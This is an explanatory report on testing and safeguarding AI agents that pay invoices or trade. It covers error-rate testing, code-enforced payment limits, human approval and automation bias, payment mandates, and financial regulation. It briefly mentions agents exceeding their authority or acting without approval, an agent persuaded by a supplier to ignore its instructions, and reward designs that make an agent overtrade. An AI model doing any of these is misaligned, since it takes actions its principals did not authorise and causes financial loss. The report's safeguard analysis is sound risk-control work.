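The next step is to let the agent work on live invoices alongside the clerks, because past invoices can't show how it handles this month's. It should have access to the same records as the clerks but no power to pay. For each invoice, the company compares the payment the agent would have made with the one the clerk made. The company should save the agent's proposal before anyone corrects it, since otherwise it will be measuring the clerk's work instead of the agent's. The clerks shouldn't see the proposal before they make their own decision, because they might copy it.

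At 400 payments a month, the furniture maker would again need six months of this testing to support its limit of one error in 800, even if the agent made no mistakes. The test also leaves out everything that happens after a payment. Because the agent doesn't send any orders, it never has to handle a lost confirmation or work from books that contain its own errors. Faults like the delayed orders in Li's experiment appear only once the agent can act.

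### Raising the limit in stages

When the agent begins making payments, the company can start with small sums and raise the limit as the evidence grows. The earlier figures give a rough schedule. The furniture maker accepts an average loss of EUR 500 a month over 400 payments, or EUR 1.25 per payment, and expects to recover 80% of any misdirected sum. If it assumes the highest error rate consistent with the evidence, p, the largest payment it should permit is EUR 1.25 / (0.2 × p).

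| Error-free payments so far | Upper limit on the error rate | Largest payment the agent may send |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | EUR 125 |
| 299 | 1% | EUR 625 |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% | EUR 6,250 |

On this schedule, the agent can't pay Musterholz's EUR 12,480 until it has handled about 6,000 payments without an error, which would take 15 months. A manager might reasonably find that too cautious, because the true error rate is probably below the upper limit. But the schedule is also too lenient, because an agent that pays EUR 100 bills correctly may not do as well with EUR 5,000 ones. Larger invoices more often involve part-deliveries, credit notes and negotiated discounts. Each stage should therefore include some tests on payments of the size the next stage will allow.

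Pan and colleagues recommend a similar order. They would limit early use to tasks where a human confirms the result, and allow irreversible actions only after the controls around the agent have been shown to work in real use.

### After launch

The company still needs to check a sample of payments every month, because suppliers change and vendors update their models. The Princeton researchers recommend retesting agents regularly, since performance can get worse without anyone noticing. If the furniture maker checks 59 random payments a month and an update raises the error rate to 5%, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one error that month. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 45%, so it might take several months to notice.

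An accounts department should record how many payments the agent made as well as how many went wrong, since eight errors in a month could be an improvement on six if the agent made twice as many payments. Errors also tend to come in groups, which makes trends hard to judge. Pan and colleagues studied how often self-driving cars in California left autonomous mode per mile between 2017 and 2019. They couldn't distinguish Waymo's apparent decline of about 2% a month from no change at all, after allowing for the fact that the number of events varied more from month to month than independent events would. A fall from six payment errors to two may likewise not mean that the agent has improved.

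After each change to the model, the prompt or the tools, the company has to test the affected parts again. This is difficult for a small business if its vendor replaces the model every three months, because a test that takes six months of live payments will never finish. Replaying old invoices is much faster, and the furniture maker can add every mistake it finds to the collection. But once developers have adjusted the agent until it passes those invoices, a perfect score shows mainly that the old mistakes haven't returned, so the company needs new invoices to estimate the error rate.

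### Very rare, very large losses

In the earlier example, Agent B could make only one error in about 250,000 payments to lose no more money than Agent A. To show that Agent B meets this standard, a company would need about 750,000 error-free payments. At 10,000 payments a month, that would take more than six years, and by then the company would have replaced the model several times.

A company can shorten the search for problems that it knows about. Pan and colleagues describe accelerated testing, in which engineers deliberately create difficult conditions, such as altered inputs and faulty tools, instead of waiting for them. Suppose one invoice in 500 comes from a supplier that has just merged with another, and the agent gets 10% of these wrong. In ordinary use, such an error would appear about once in 5,000 payments, but a test with 50 of these invoices would reveal about five errors. The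 company then has to multiply the 10% by the share of such invoices, one in 500, to find that they add 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate.

Testing works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Knight Capital's old Power Peg function had been unused for nine years when a faulty installation turned it on. Even a billion correct orders before then would have given no evidence of what the new combination of programs would do.

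An error-free test also doesn't show how large a mistake could be. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of agents do little harm and a few are catastrophic, so the average of the losses seen so far can be badly misleading. Chatrath and colleagues allow companies to set a limit on the average loss in the worst cases instead. That is the right quantity to worry about, but it is hard to measure, since the worst 0.1% of 3,000 payments is three payments. If those three are correct, the company still doesn't know what the agent might do with a EUR 250,000 invoice. However, it can set the payment tool to block payments that large.

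## What safeguards let an imperfect agent act on money?

A cap that blocks a EUR 250,000 payment works even if nobody has tested the agent on invoices that large. The furniture maker can put several such safeguards between its agent and the bank.

### The model proposes and ordinary code pays

So far, the program has run create_payment as soon as the model requested it. The furniture maker could instead give the agent a tool that only adds a proposed payment to a queue. A separate program, with no language model in it, would check each proposal against fixed rules and send the order to the bank if the proposal passes. Only this separate program would have the bank login.

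The company could write the same rules into the agent's instructions, but a model can miss an instruction, and a persuasive supplier might get it to ignore one. Code that compares an amount with EUR 15,000 gives the same result every time. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for agents that shop for consumers. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also requires ordinary, predictable code for every check on a purchase, even at a merchant that otherwise uses an agent. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, even well-behaved agents need tighter limits than people do, because the same request can produce different behaviour each time.

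### The Musterholz invoice, check by check

The table follows invoice INV-20871, for EUR 12,480.00, from the agent's request to the bank statement.

| Safeguard | An error it stops | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tool that makes only single payments in euro | A monthly standing order | An invented account number |
| List of permitted payees | An invented account number | The account of another permitted supplier |
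| Limits on amount and frequency | EUR 1,248,000.00 | EUR 12,840.00, with two digits swapped |
| Payee-name check | The account of another permitted supplier | The right payee and the wrong amount |
| Matching against the invoice and purchase order | EUR 12,840.00 | A second payment of the same invoice |
| Idempotency key | A second payment after a lost confirmation | A bill that a colleague has already paid by hand |
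| Preview that shows recent payments to the supplier | A bill that a colleague has already paid by hand | A credit note missing from the preview |
| Dual approval | A missing credit note, if the manager remembers it | A mistake that looks normal to both people |
| Delay before the payment becomes final | A mistake that somebody notices the same day | A mistake that nobody notices in time |
| Reconciliation | None, but it finds duplicate and missing payments | The right amount and reference in the wrong account |
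| Means of stopping the agent | Further payments after somebody finds a mistake | Payments that are already final |

The narrowest tool would take only an invoice number. It would look up the account in the supplier records and the amount in the invoice records, so the agent couldn't mistype either. But if the agent also enters new invoices into those records, it can make the same mistake there.

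The list of permitted payees needs protection too, because an agent that could edit it could add a wrong account and then pay into it. If Musterholz writes that it has a new bank account, somebody has to check that the name on the account matches and that Musterholz itself requested the change. PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026) describes the same two checks for banks.

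A limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making too many payments, so the company also needs a daily limit. The company makes about 20 payments a day, worth EUR 100,000 in total, so a limit of EUR 150,000 would leave room for busy days. An agent that went badly wrong could still misdirect EUR 150,000 before the next morning's reconciliation. Customers in the EU can also ask their bank to cap their instant transfers, which would help if the company's own program had a fault.

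When the bank warns that a payee's name doesn't match, the paying program should block the payment rather than leave the decision to the model. The program should also create the idempotency key from the invoice number, since a model might generate a new key when it retries.

Matching works best if the company also compares the invoice with the delivery note, which shows whether the timber arrived. Companies often tolerate small differences to allow for things like freight charges. A 2% tolerance would let through an overcharge of up to about EUR 250 on this invoice.

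A delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the payments. The furniture maker could hold them until four o'clock, or send ordinary transfers dated for a later day, which EU law generally lets it withdraw until the end of the business day before that date. Citibank noticed its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders a day later, so even a short hold might have prevented it. A trading agent can't wait so easily, because the price may move while it waits.

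To stop the agent, the company should cut off the paying program's access to the bank and empty the queue, because a message to the agent might not be enough and dozens of its proposals could already be waiting. The program can also stop by itself, for example after three blocked proposals in an hour. This would limit the damage from an agent that misreads every invoice with a certain layout.

### What fixed rules cost

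Suppose Musterholz delivers only half the timber, and the two companies agree by email that the furniture maker will pay EUR 6,240 now and the rest in June. The agent can read the email and propose the right payment, but the program blocks it because the amount doesn't match the invoice. If a clerk releases it by hand, the program may block the June payment too, because it has already recorded an idempotency key for INV-20871.

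The programmer could add a rule for instalments, but the agent could then make new mistakes, such as treating a full invoice as the first of two. Without the rule, a clerk has to handle these cases. If one invoice in ten is unusual, the clerk will have 40 to handle each month, and some suppliers will get their money late.

This is a real loss, because the ability to read an email and adapt is the main reason to use a language model instead of ordinary accounting software. For payments, it is probably worth accepting, because a clerk can correct a wrongly blocked payment more easily than a wrongly sent one. The agent can still read emails, find the purchase order and write to the supplier about the missing timber.

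### How many errors remain

Suppose 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, and the paying program and a manager who approves payments each catch 90% of the wrong ones. If they miss errors independently, the residual error rate is:

2% × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.02%

That is one payment in 5,000, well within the furniture maker's limit of one in 800. If they miss the same errors, like the earlier manager who read only the agent's summary, the rate is ten times higher:

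2% × 0.10 = 0.2%

The truth is usually somewhere in between, and it depends on how many of the program's missed errors the manager catches.

| Share of the program's missed errors that the manager catches | Residual error rate | Wrong payments a year, out of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02% | About 1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | About 5 |
| None | 0.2% | About 10 |

To stay within its limit, the furniture maker needs the manager to catch at least 37.5% of the remaining errors. These are the difficult ones, so the manager may catch a smaller share of them than the 90% they catch overall.

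The company can plant mistakes to measure how often the program and the manager miss the same ones. If it puts 1,000 wrong proposals through a copy of its system, the program and the manager should each miss about 100. About 10 will get past both if their misses are independent, and about 100 if they miss the same ones. But the planted mistakes have to resemble the agent's real ones, or the test will overstate how well the checks work.

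Checks also stop correct payments. If the program and the manager each wrongly stop 3% of them, the company will hold up about 23 correct payments a month along with 8 wrong ones. Staff who find that about three in four alarms are false may start to approve flagged payments without checking them.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Managers may catch fewer than 90% of errors. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell US$58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. This created an order to sell shares worth US$444 billion.

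The trader did check the total. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and showed a value of −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value. The order then met these controls:

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Limits that the trader couldn't override | They stopped US$248 billion |
| A window with 711 warnings | The trader overrode all the warnings that allowed it |
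| A final confirmation showing about US$196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | They stopped US$7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | They halted orders worth US$163 billion |
| Two teams that monitored trading | Neither warned the trader |

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, counts 711 warnings. Of these, 65 were about limits that nobody at the desk could override, and the other 646 were optional. The window showed only 18 warnings at a time, and the trader could override the optional ones without scrolling down. One optional warning concerned the value of the whole order, but it gave no figure because of the missing data.

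Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader checked a separate system showing the desk's overall risk and saw a large and growing position that made no sense. Cancelling the order took several attempts. By then Citigroup had sold US$1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader intended, and a broad index of European shares had fallen by about 4% within five minutes. The firm lost US$48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000.

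The law firm Linklaters says in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that automated systems blocked 95% of the order and manual controls failed to catch the rest. A better automatic limit would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard cap on the total value of an order since 2013, set at US$4 billion in 2022, but the bank had never introduced it in London.

Automatic limits need review too. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending trading in a share from a 5% price movement to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold until after the incident. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

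One case can't show how often approval fails, and regulators don't publish notices about mistakes that an attentive trader caught. The trader was also confirming their own order, not an agent's. But the incident shows that confirmation offers little protection if the person reads only the number they expect to see.

### Do people catch a computer's mistakes?

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how people respond to automated advice. Students watched the instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid didn't mention a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

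Students in a simulator have less at stake than professionals. But Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of decision software, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

A defender of human approval could reply that it works better when people approve few things and have good information about each. There is some evidence for this. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A manager who approves all 400 of the furniture maker's payments is in an even worse position, because only about one in 500 is wrong after the program's checks.

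Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose software warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately serious warnings at the hospital where the software ranked warnings by severity, and 10% at the hospital where it didn't. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and doctors are sometimes right to ignore a warning, but the result fits what happened at Citigroup.

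The furniture maker could therefore have the manager review only about 20 payments a month, such as large ones, first payments to a new account and invoices that almost match. The manager should see the original invoice, not just the agent's summary. Better still, the manager could type in the invoice amount before seeing the agent's figure, and the program could compare the two. In Barchard and Pace's experiment with typed data, entering everything twice worked far better than checking by eye.

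This leaves 380 payments a month that the program makes without a person's approval. The company should therefore have a person approve the 20 payments where errors are likely or would be expensive, and check a random sample of the others afterwards.

### Limits that US brokers must enforce

Securities regulation offers a working model of automatic limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), usually called the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It requires them to maintain controls that systematically limit their financial risk, including when customers trade through the broker's access.

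The controls have to work before an order leaves the firm. They must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that are outside sensible limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker has to consider orders placed over a short period together as well as one by one. A customer can't switch the controls off, because the broker generally has to keep them under its direct and exclusive control. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, brokers must test the controls periodically, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

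The rule is the same whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent chose the trade. The furniture maker could adopt most of it for payments by putting its limits in the program that makes the payments, where the agent can't change them.

The rule lets each broker choose suitable limits, and a broker can choose badly or fail to connect a limit to any system that enforces it. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that no system enforced, and the SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight. Even well-chosen limits would let through an order for a normal number of the wrong company's shares, because the order's size and price would look normal.

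### What a signed mandate proves

The furniture maker controls the program that pays its bills. A consumer whose agent shops around does not control a payment program at each merchant, so the merchants and payment companies have to enforce the consumer's limits. Google, Visa and Mastercard are building systems for this.

AP2 records the limits in a mandate, a statement that the customer signs digitally. The signature comes from a secret key and covers the exact text, so any later change to the text makes it invalid. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants a pair of shoes as soon as the price drops below $100. The purchase might go like this:

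1. The agent drafts a mandate with the acceptable shoes, the permitted shops and the maximum price.
2. A trusted screen, which may not use a language model, shows the mandate to the customer, who signs it with a fingerprint or similar check.
3. Days later, the agent finds the shoes for $95. The shop sends it a signed description of the order.
4. The agent signs a second mandate for this particular order and sends it along with the customer's mandate.
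5. The shop and the company that holds the customer's card details check that the order fits the limits. If it does, the payment goes ahead.

If the shop can't tell whether the order matches what the customer asked for, it can ask the customer to confirm it. AP2 also forbids the agent from reusing the customer's mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. An agent that gets no reply therefore has to wait, which avoids a duplicate order but may leave the customer without shoes.

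Mastercard developed a similar system with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the customer authorised. Visa lets the consumer approve purchase instructions, and it checks the agent's signature before releasing card details. The industry may settle on common rules, since the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins, is developing a specification from Google's and Mastercard's contributions.

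The customer's signature proves that the customer authorised the limits, not that the purchase was right. Fourez mentions buying "a specific item in the right size" as something people might ask an agent to do. Suppose the mandate allows any running shoes under $100 from two shops, and the agent buys the wrong size. The price and the shop are within the limits, and every signature is valid. Under Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. The record would help to show which size the customer wanted, but the payment check wouldn't stop the agent from buying another.

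AP2 lets the customer list exact product codes, which can specify the size. The agent then can't buy a similar pair if the chosen one sells out, so the customer, like the furniture maker, has to choose between safety and flexibility.

The limits can also be wrong from the start, because the agent drafts them. If it misunderstands the request and writes $1,000 instead of $100, the customer has to notice the error before signing. This human approval has the same weakness as the trader's click at Citigroup, although a short mandate is easier to read than 711 warnings.

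*The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says an early question in a dispute is whether the agent stayed within the authority the customer gave it. A mandate makes this easier to answer, but the answer won't always favour the customer. Someone who signed for "any running shoes under $100" will struggle to argue that a $95 pair was unauthorised. *ADRP* (2026), a proposal for handling disputes between agents, points out that proof of what an agent did doesn't show that the result satisfied the customer's instructions. It predicts that disputes will shift to what the instructions meant.

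A mandate would be more useful against a payment to the wrong recipient, such as the $900 that the Ohio customer's agent sent to a former landlord. If the customer had signed a list of permitted payees that left out the former landlord, checking the payment against that list would have blocked it. But AP2's first version was designed mainly for cards, with bank transfers planned for later, so it wouldn't yet help a customer who pays rent from a bank account.

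## What do regulators require, and what do banks allow?

No financial regulator checks how a furniture maker pays its bills, so the company can choose which of these safeguards to adopt, if any. Banks and brokers have less freedom because supervisors examine how they control their operations. But as of late 2026, those supervisors had written few rules specifically for agents, and US supervisors had left agents out of the guidance that seemed most likely to cover them.

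### The US guidance on model risk

Banks have long used statistical models to decide things like who gets a loan. Regulators use the term "model risk" for the danger of losses from a model that is badly built or used for the wrong purpose. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, the three federal agencies that supervise US banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

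The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to test a model before using it, compare its output with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. It also calls for experts with the independence to object and the authority to force changes to question the model. A bank would want much the same evidence about a payment agent, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

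The agencies' definition of a model would not have fitted agents well anyway. It covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce "quantitative estimates", and it excludes software that follows fixed rules. If a bank built its own version of the furniture maker's system, the guidance would cover very little of it.

| Part of the bank's payment system | Does the guidance cover it? |
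|---|---|
| A statistical model that estimates whether a payment is fraudulent | Yes |
| An agent that reads invoices and proposes payments | No, because it is agentic AI |
| A program that blocks payments above a fixed limit | No, because it follows fixed rules |

The agent is still subject to other requirements. The same footnote tells banks to use their general risk management and governance to choose controls for any tool that the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are therefore not exempt from supervisors' general expectations of banks. Payment and liability laws still apply, and the agencies can still act against "unsafe or unsound practices". A bank that let an untested agent send large payments without a limit would risk such action.

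Even if the guidance covered agents, it would only be advice. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and they expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, would follow "in the near future". Such a request seeks public comment, usually well before an agency proposes anything. On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies appear not to have issued it by early December.

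Regulators have a decent case for waiting, because the best agents roughly doubled their scores on the simulated banking tasks between March and late 2026, and detailed rules written in April might already be out of date. But banks are choosing their controls now, and each has to guess what its supervisor will think of them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite of what the federal agencies did.

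Relying on general risk management also works only if examiners are willing to object when a bank manages risk poorly. The agencies have recently made it harder for examiners to criticize banks and escalate their criticisms. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap those policies because of the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

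### What the OCC tells its examiners

In November the OCC published something much closer to guidance on agents. *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in normal business. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term includes an ordinary agent that pays invoices.

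The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. In the OCC's (2026) example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This principle is sensible, as the earlier comparison of Agents A and B showed, because a bank that reserved its strictest checks for its most advanced models could easily neglect a simple agent that sends money.

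Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors a bank may consider when it rates an agent's risk, including whether the agent's actions are reversible, how much they could cost customers, and what the agent has permission to do. A bank may also write down, before launch and after every material change, which actions the agent can take and when a person must review them.

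The OCC distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, and a human "on the loop", who watches the agent and is practically able to intervene. Watching is of little use for an instant transfer unless the bank holds the payment. It works better for a job like sorting customers' complaints, where an employee can move a misfiled complaint to the right department the next day.

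The framework also suggests that banks monitor rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance, and plan for outside agents that use channels meant for customers.

None of this binds a bank. Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations, and the OCC mostly says what a bank "may" or "could" do. But examiners can use the framework to decide what to ask, so a bank would be wise to have answers ready. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a duplicate payment made by an agent counts as an ordinary operational loss.

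State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Three top US regulators have also asked banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

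### What FINRA expects of brokers

FINRA applies its existing rules to agents. Rule 3110, which is binding, requires a broker to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, says the rules are meant to be technology-neutral, so a broker whose agent buys the wrong shares can't defend itself by arguing that no rule mentions agents.

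Besides agents that act without approval or exceed their authority, FINRA names these risks:

| Risk | How it could appear in a trading agent |
|---|---|
| Decisions that are hard to trace | Nobody can reconstruct why the agent sold a customer's bonds |
| Misuse of sensitive data | The agent puts one customer's holdings in a message to another |
| Lack of specialist knowledge | The agent doesn't know that a fund charges a fee for early sales |
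| Badly designed rewards | Developers reward the agent for completed trades, so it trades too often |

The general weaknesses of generative AI, such as invented facts and bias, come on top of these.

FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where a person should step in, how to record the agent's actions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of the model was in use, and regularly checking for errors. The version matters because the vendor may replace the model. If a broker finds that its agent has misread an order, it needs to know which version made the mistake before it can look for similar errors.

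These are suggestions, and a firm could meet Rule 3110 in other ways. They also apply to a use that is still uncommon. The most common use of generative AI among FINRA's members is summarising documents and extracting information from them.

### Singapore, the UK and the EU

Other financial centres have also mostly relied on general rules, but their guidance covers agents, unlike that of the US agencies.

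| | Binding rules that can apply to an agent | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| US | Payment law, FINRA's Rule 3110, market access limits for brokers, the ban on unsafe banking practices | Model risk guidance (without agents), the OCC's framework for examiners |
| Singapore | Limits on downtime for banks' critical systems | Proposed guidelines on AI risk, a voluntary framework for agents |
| UK | Customer authentication, the Consumer Duty, senior managers' personal responsibility | The PRA's expectations on model risk |
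| EU | Customer authentication, rules on banks' computer systems, parts of the AI Act | Regulators' answers on how the rules apply |

In **Singapore**, the central bank and financial regulator, MAS, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that explicitly cover agents. Financial firms would keep a list of their uses of AI and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once MAS issued the final version. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses how risky a firm is. In January 2026 another Singaporean agency, IMDA, published a voluntary framework for agents in all industries. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an action that is hard to reverse.

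MAS's binding reliability rule limits unexpected downtime in a bank's critical systems to four hours in any 12 months, or about 0.05% of the time. An agent could comply with this rule and still pay the wrong supplier every day. Downtime is much easier to regulate than accuracy, because everybody can agree on when a system was down.

The **UK** has two binding rules that make it hard for a bank to blame its agent. Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, firms must, whatever technology they use, avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Regulators can also take action against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The FCA's planned framework for agents would add to these rules.

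The PRA's guidance on model risk, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024. Its definition of a model includes methods whose output is not a number, so a language model can count as one, which it cannot under the US guidance. However, SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, which excludes most small banks.

In the **EU**, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, brokers and payment firms since January 2025. They must test their computer systems, report major incidents, and keep control over their technology vendors. DORA does not mention agents, but an agent that runs on a vendor's model is part of a bank's computer systems, like any other software. Firms that trade by algorithm must also test their algorithms, check each order against limits before sending it, and be able to cancel all open orders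 at once.

The EU's AI Act is better known but affects payments less. Its strictest requirements are for high-risk uses, which in finance include judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not paying bills. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, but a delay would make little difference to a payment agent.

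European supervisors also worry about larger failures than a misdirected invoice. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank fear AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected, so they are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

### When a European customer must approve a payment

The EU rule that most directly affects personal agents is **strong customer authentication**, which banks have generally had to apply to electronic payments since 2019. The customer must confirm their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the confirmation must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, and the customer must be able to see both.

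This gives the customer a chance to catch a wrong payment. If an agent prepared a transfer of EUR 900 to a former landlord, the customer would see the landlord's name before tapping "confirm", but might tap it anyway, as the trader at Citigroup did.

Banks may skip the confirmation in some cases, including payments to a payee on a list the customer has approved, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments of up to EUR 30 within an overall limit. An agent could pay a fixed rent without asking the customer to confirm it each month. It could generally pay a varying electricity bill without confirmation only if the supplier were on the approved list.

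The rules are more flexible for companies. A bank can skip the confirmation for a business that uses a secure corporate payment process, if the national regulator is satisfied that the process is safe enough. Without such an arrangement, an employee of the furniture maker would have to confirm the payments made by its invoice program.

A bank may also skip the confirmation for a transfer that looks low-risk, up to a limit that rises as the bank's fraud rate falls.

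| Highest permitted fraud rate on transfers, by value | Largest transfer without confirmation |
|---|---|
| 0.015% | EUR 100 |
| 0.01% | EUR 250 |
| 0.005% | EUR 500 |

A bank whose fraud rate stays above the permitted level for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption. The rate is fraud as a share of the money sent, so one large fraud can count for more than many small ones.

This is similar to the furniture maker's schedule, in which the agent could send larger payments once it had made enough correct ones. But the EU's figures cover fraud and other unauthorised payments, not payments that the customer approved and the agent got wrong. Regulators could write a similar rule for agents' errors, but banks would first have to record those errors separately, along with the number and value of the agents' payments. The usual records of operational losses don't do this.

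The UK has kept similar authentication rules. The EU is preparing to replace the directive behind them, but the existing requirements remain in force until the new law applies.

### Outside agents may look but not pay

US banks have set stricter limits on outside AI agents than their regulators have. Within one week in October 2026, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Approved connections could still read balances.

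The banks' distinction between reading and paying is partly technical. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can generally do anything the customer can, including send money. An approved connection instead gives the agent's developer a separate digital key, which the bank can limit to reading data and cancel without changing the customer's password. Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September, can see its users' balances, transactions and investments this way through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts.

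JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent would be "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. A spokesperson said the bank turns away agents that try to log in with customers' credentials, but supports data sharing that the customer has authorised.

There is little reported evidence of actual trouble. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) relays an Axios report that agents had at times appeared to go beyond what customers had authorised. The example is an agent that contacts customer service on the user's behalf, which is much less serious than emptying an account. Axios did not quote any bank executive directly. Morgan Stanley said it had no evidence yet of "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but it banned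 all third-party access to customers' accounts.

Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week, which its chief executive, Richard Wurster, described as not many. He thinks people aren't yet using agents much for their finances. If he is right, the lack of known losses is only weak evidence that personal agents are safe, because few people have used them in ways that could lose money.

### Which agents may act?

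Some agents already have permission to trade or spend.

| Agent | What it may do | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| Outside agents at the four US firms | Read account data through approved connections | The connection |
| ChatGPT, Claude or Grok at Scalable Capital | Analyse investments, set up savings plans and place trades | The trades |
| OpenAI's Dots | Browse the web, send email and buy things | At least the accounts it can use |
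| JPMorgan's Smart Cash, still in development | Move spare cash, if it works like other sweeps | Usually the service as a whole |

Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to outside AI models in August 2026. The models can place a trade once the user has approved it, but can't make payments or withdraw money. This limits the damage, since a mistaken trade usually costs far less than a mistaken transfer. Savings plans need more care, because a plan set up with the wrong fund keeps buying it every month until somebody notices.

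OpenAI's Dots have more freedom. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, and that they can make purchases through any account the user connects. The banks' restrictions may do little to prevent these purchases. If a customer has saved a credit card with an online shop, an agent with access to the customer's account there can buy things without logging in to the bank. The bank receives only a card payment request from a shop where the customer often buys things.

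Banks are also building their own tools. Schwab is introducing one called Charley, and JPMorgan is developing a sweep, which typically moves spare cash into an account or fund that pays more interest. The customer signs up once, and the bank makes the transfers without asking each time. A bank has good reasons to trust its own tool more than a third party's, since it can limit the accounts involved and reverse a transfer between two accounts on its own books. But it would find it harder to make the customer pay for the tool's mistakes.

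Customers seem to want something in between. PYMNTS found that 37% of the heaviest users of AI already treat it as their main tool for managing money. But it also found that consumers want an agent to ask before completing a purchase.

### Safety or deposits?

The banks say they block outside agents because of the risk to customers. An obvious alternative explanation is that they want to keep customers' deposits and attention for themselves.

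The safety explanation has good support. In Li's experiment, even the strongest models often repeated an action while the first request was still under way, and a bank can't tell whether an outside agent's developer has guarded against this. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders warned in June that banks' fraud and identity checks were not built for software that acts as the customer. An agent that is working properly may look much like a thief with a stolen password if it logs in from a data centre at 3 a.m. Banks also worry that customers will ask them for refunds, and refusing a login costs less than disputing a transfer.

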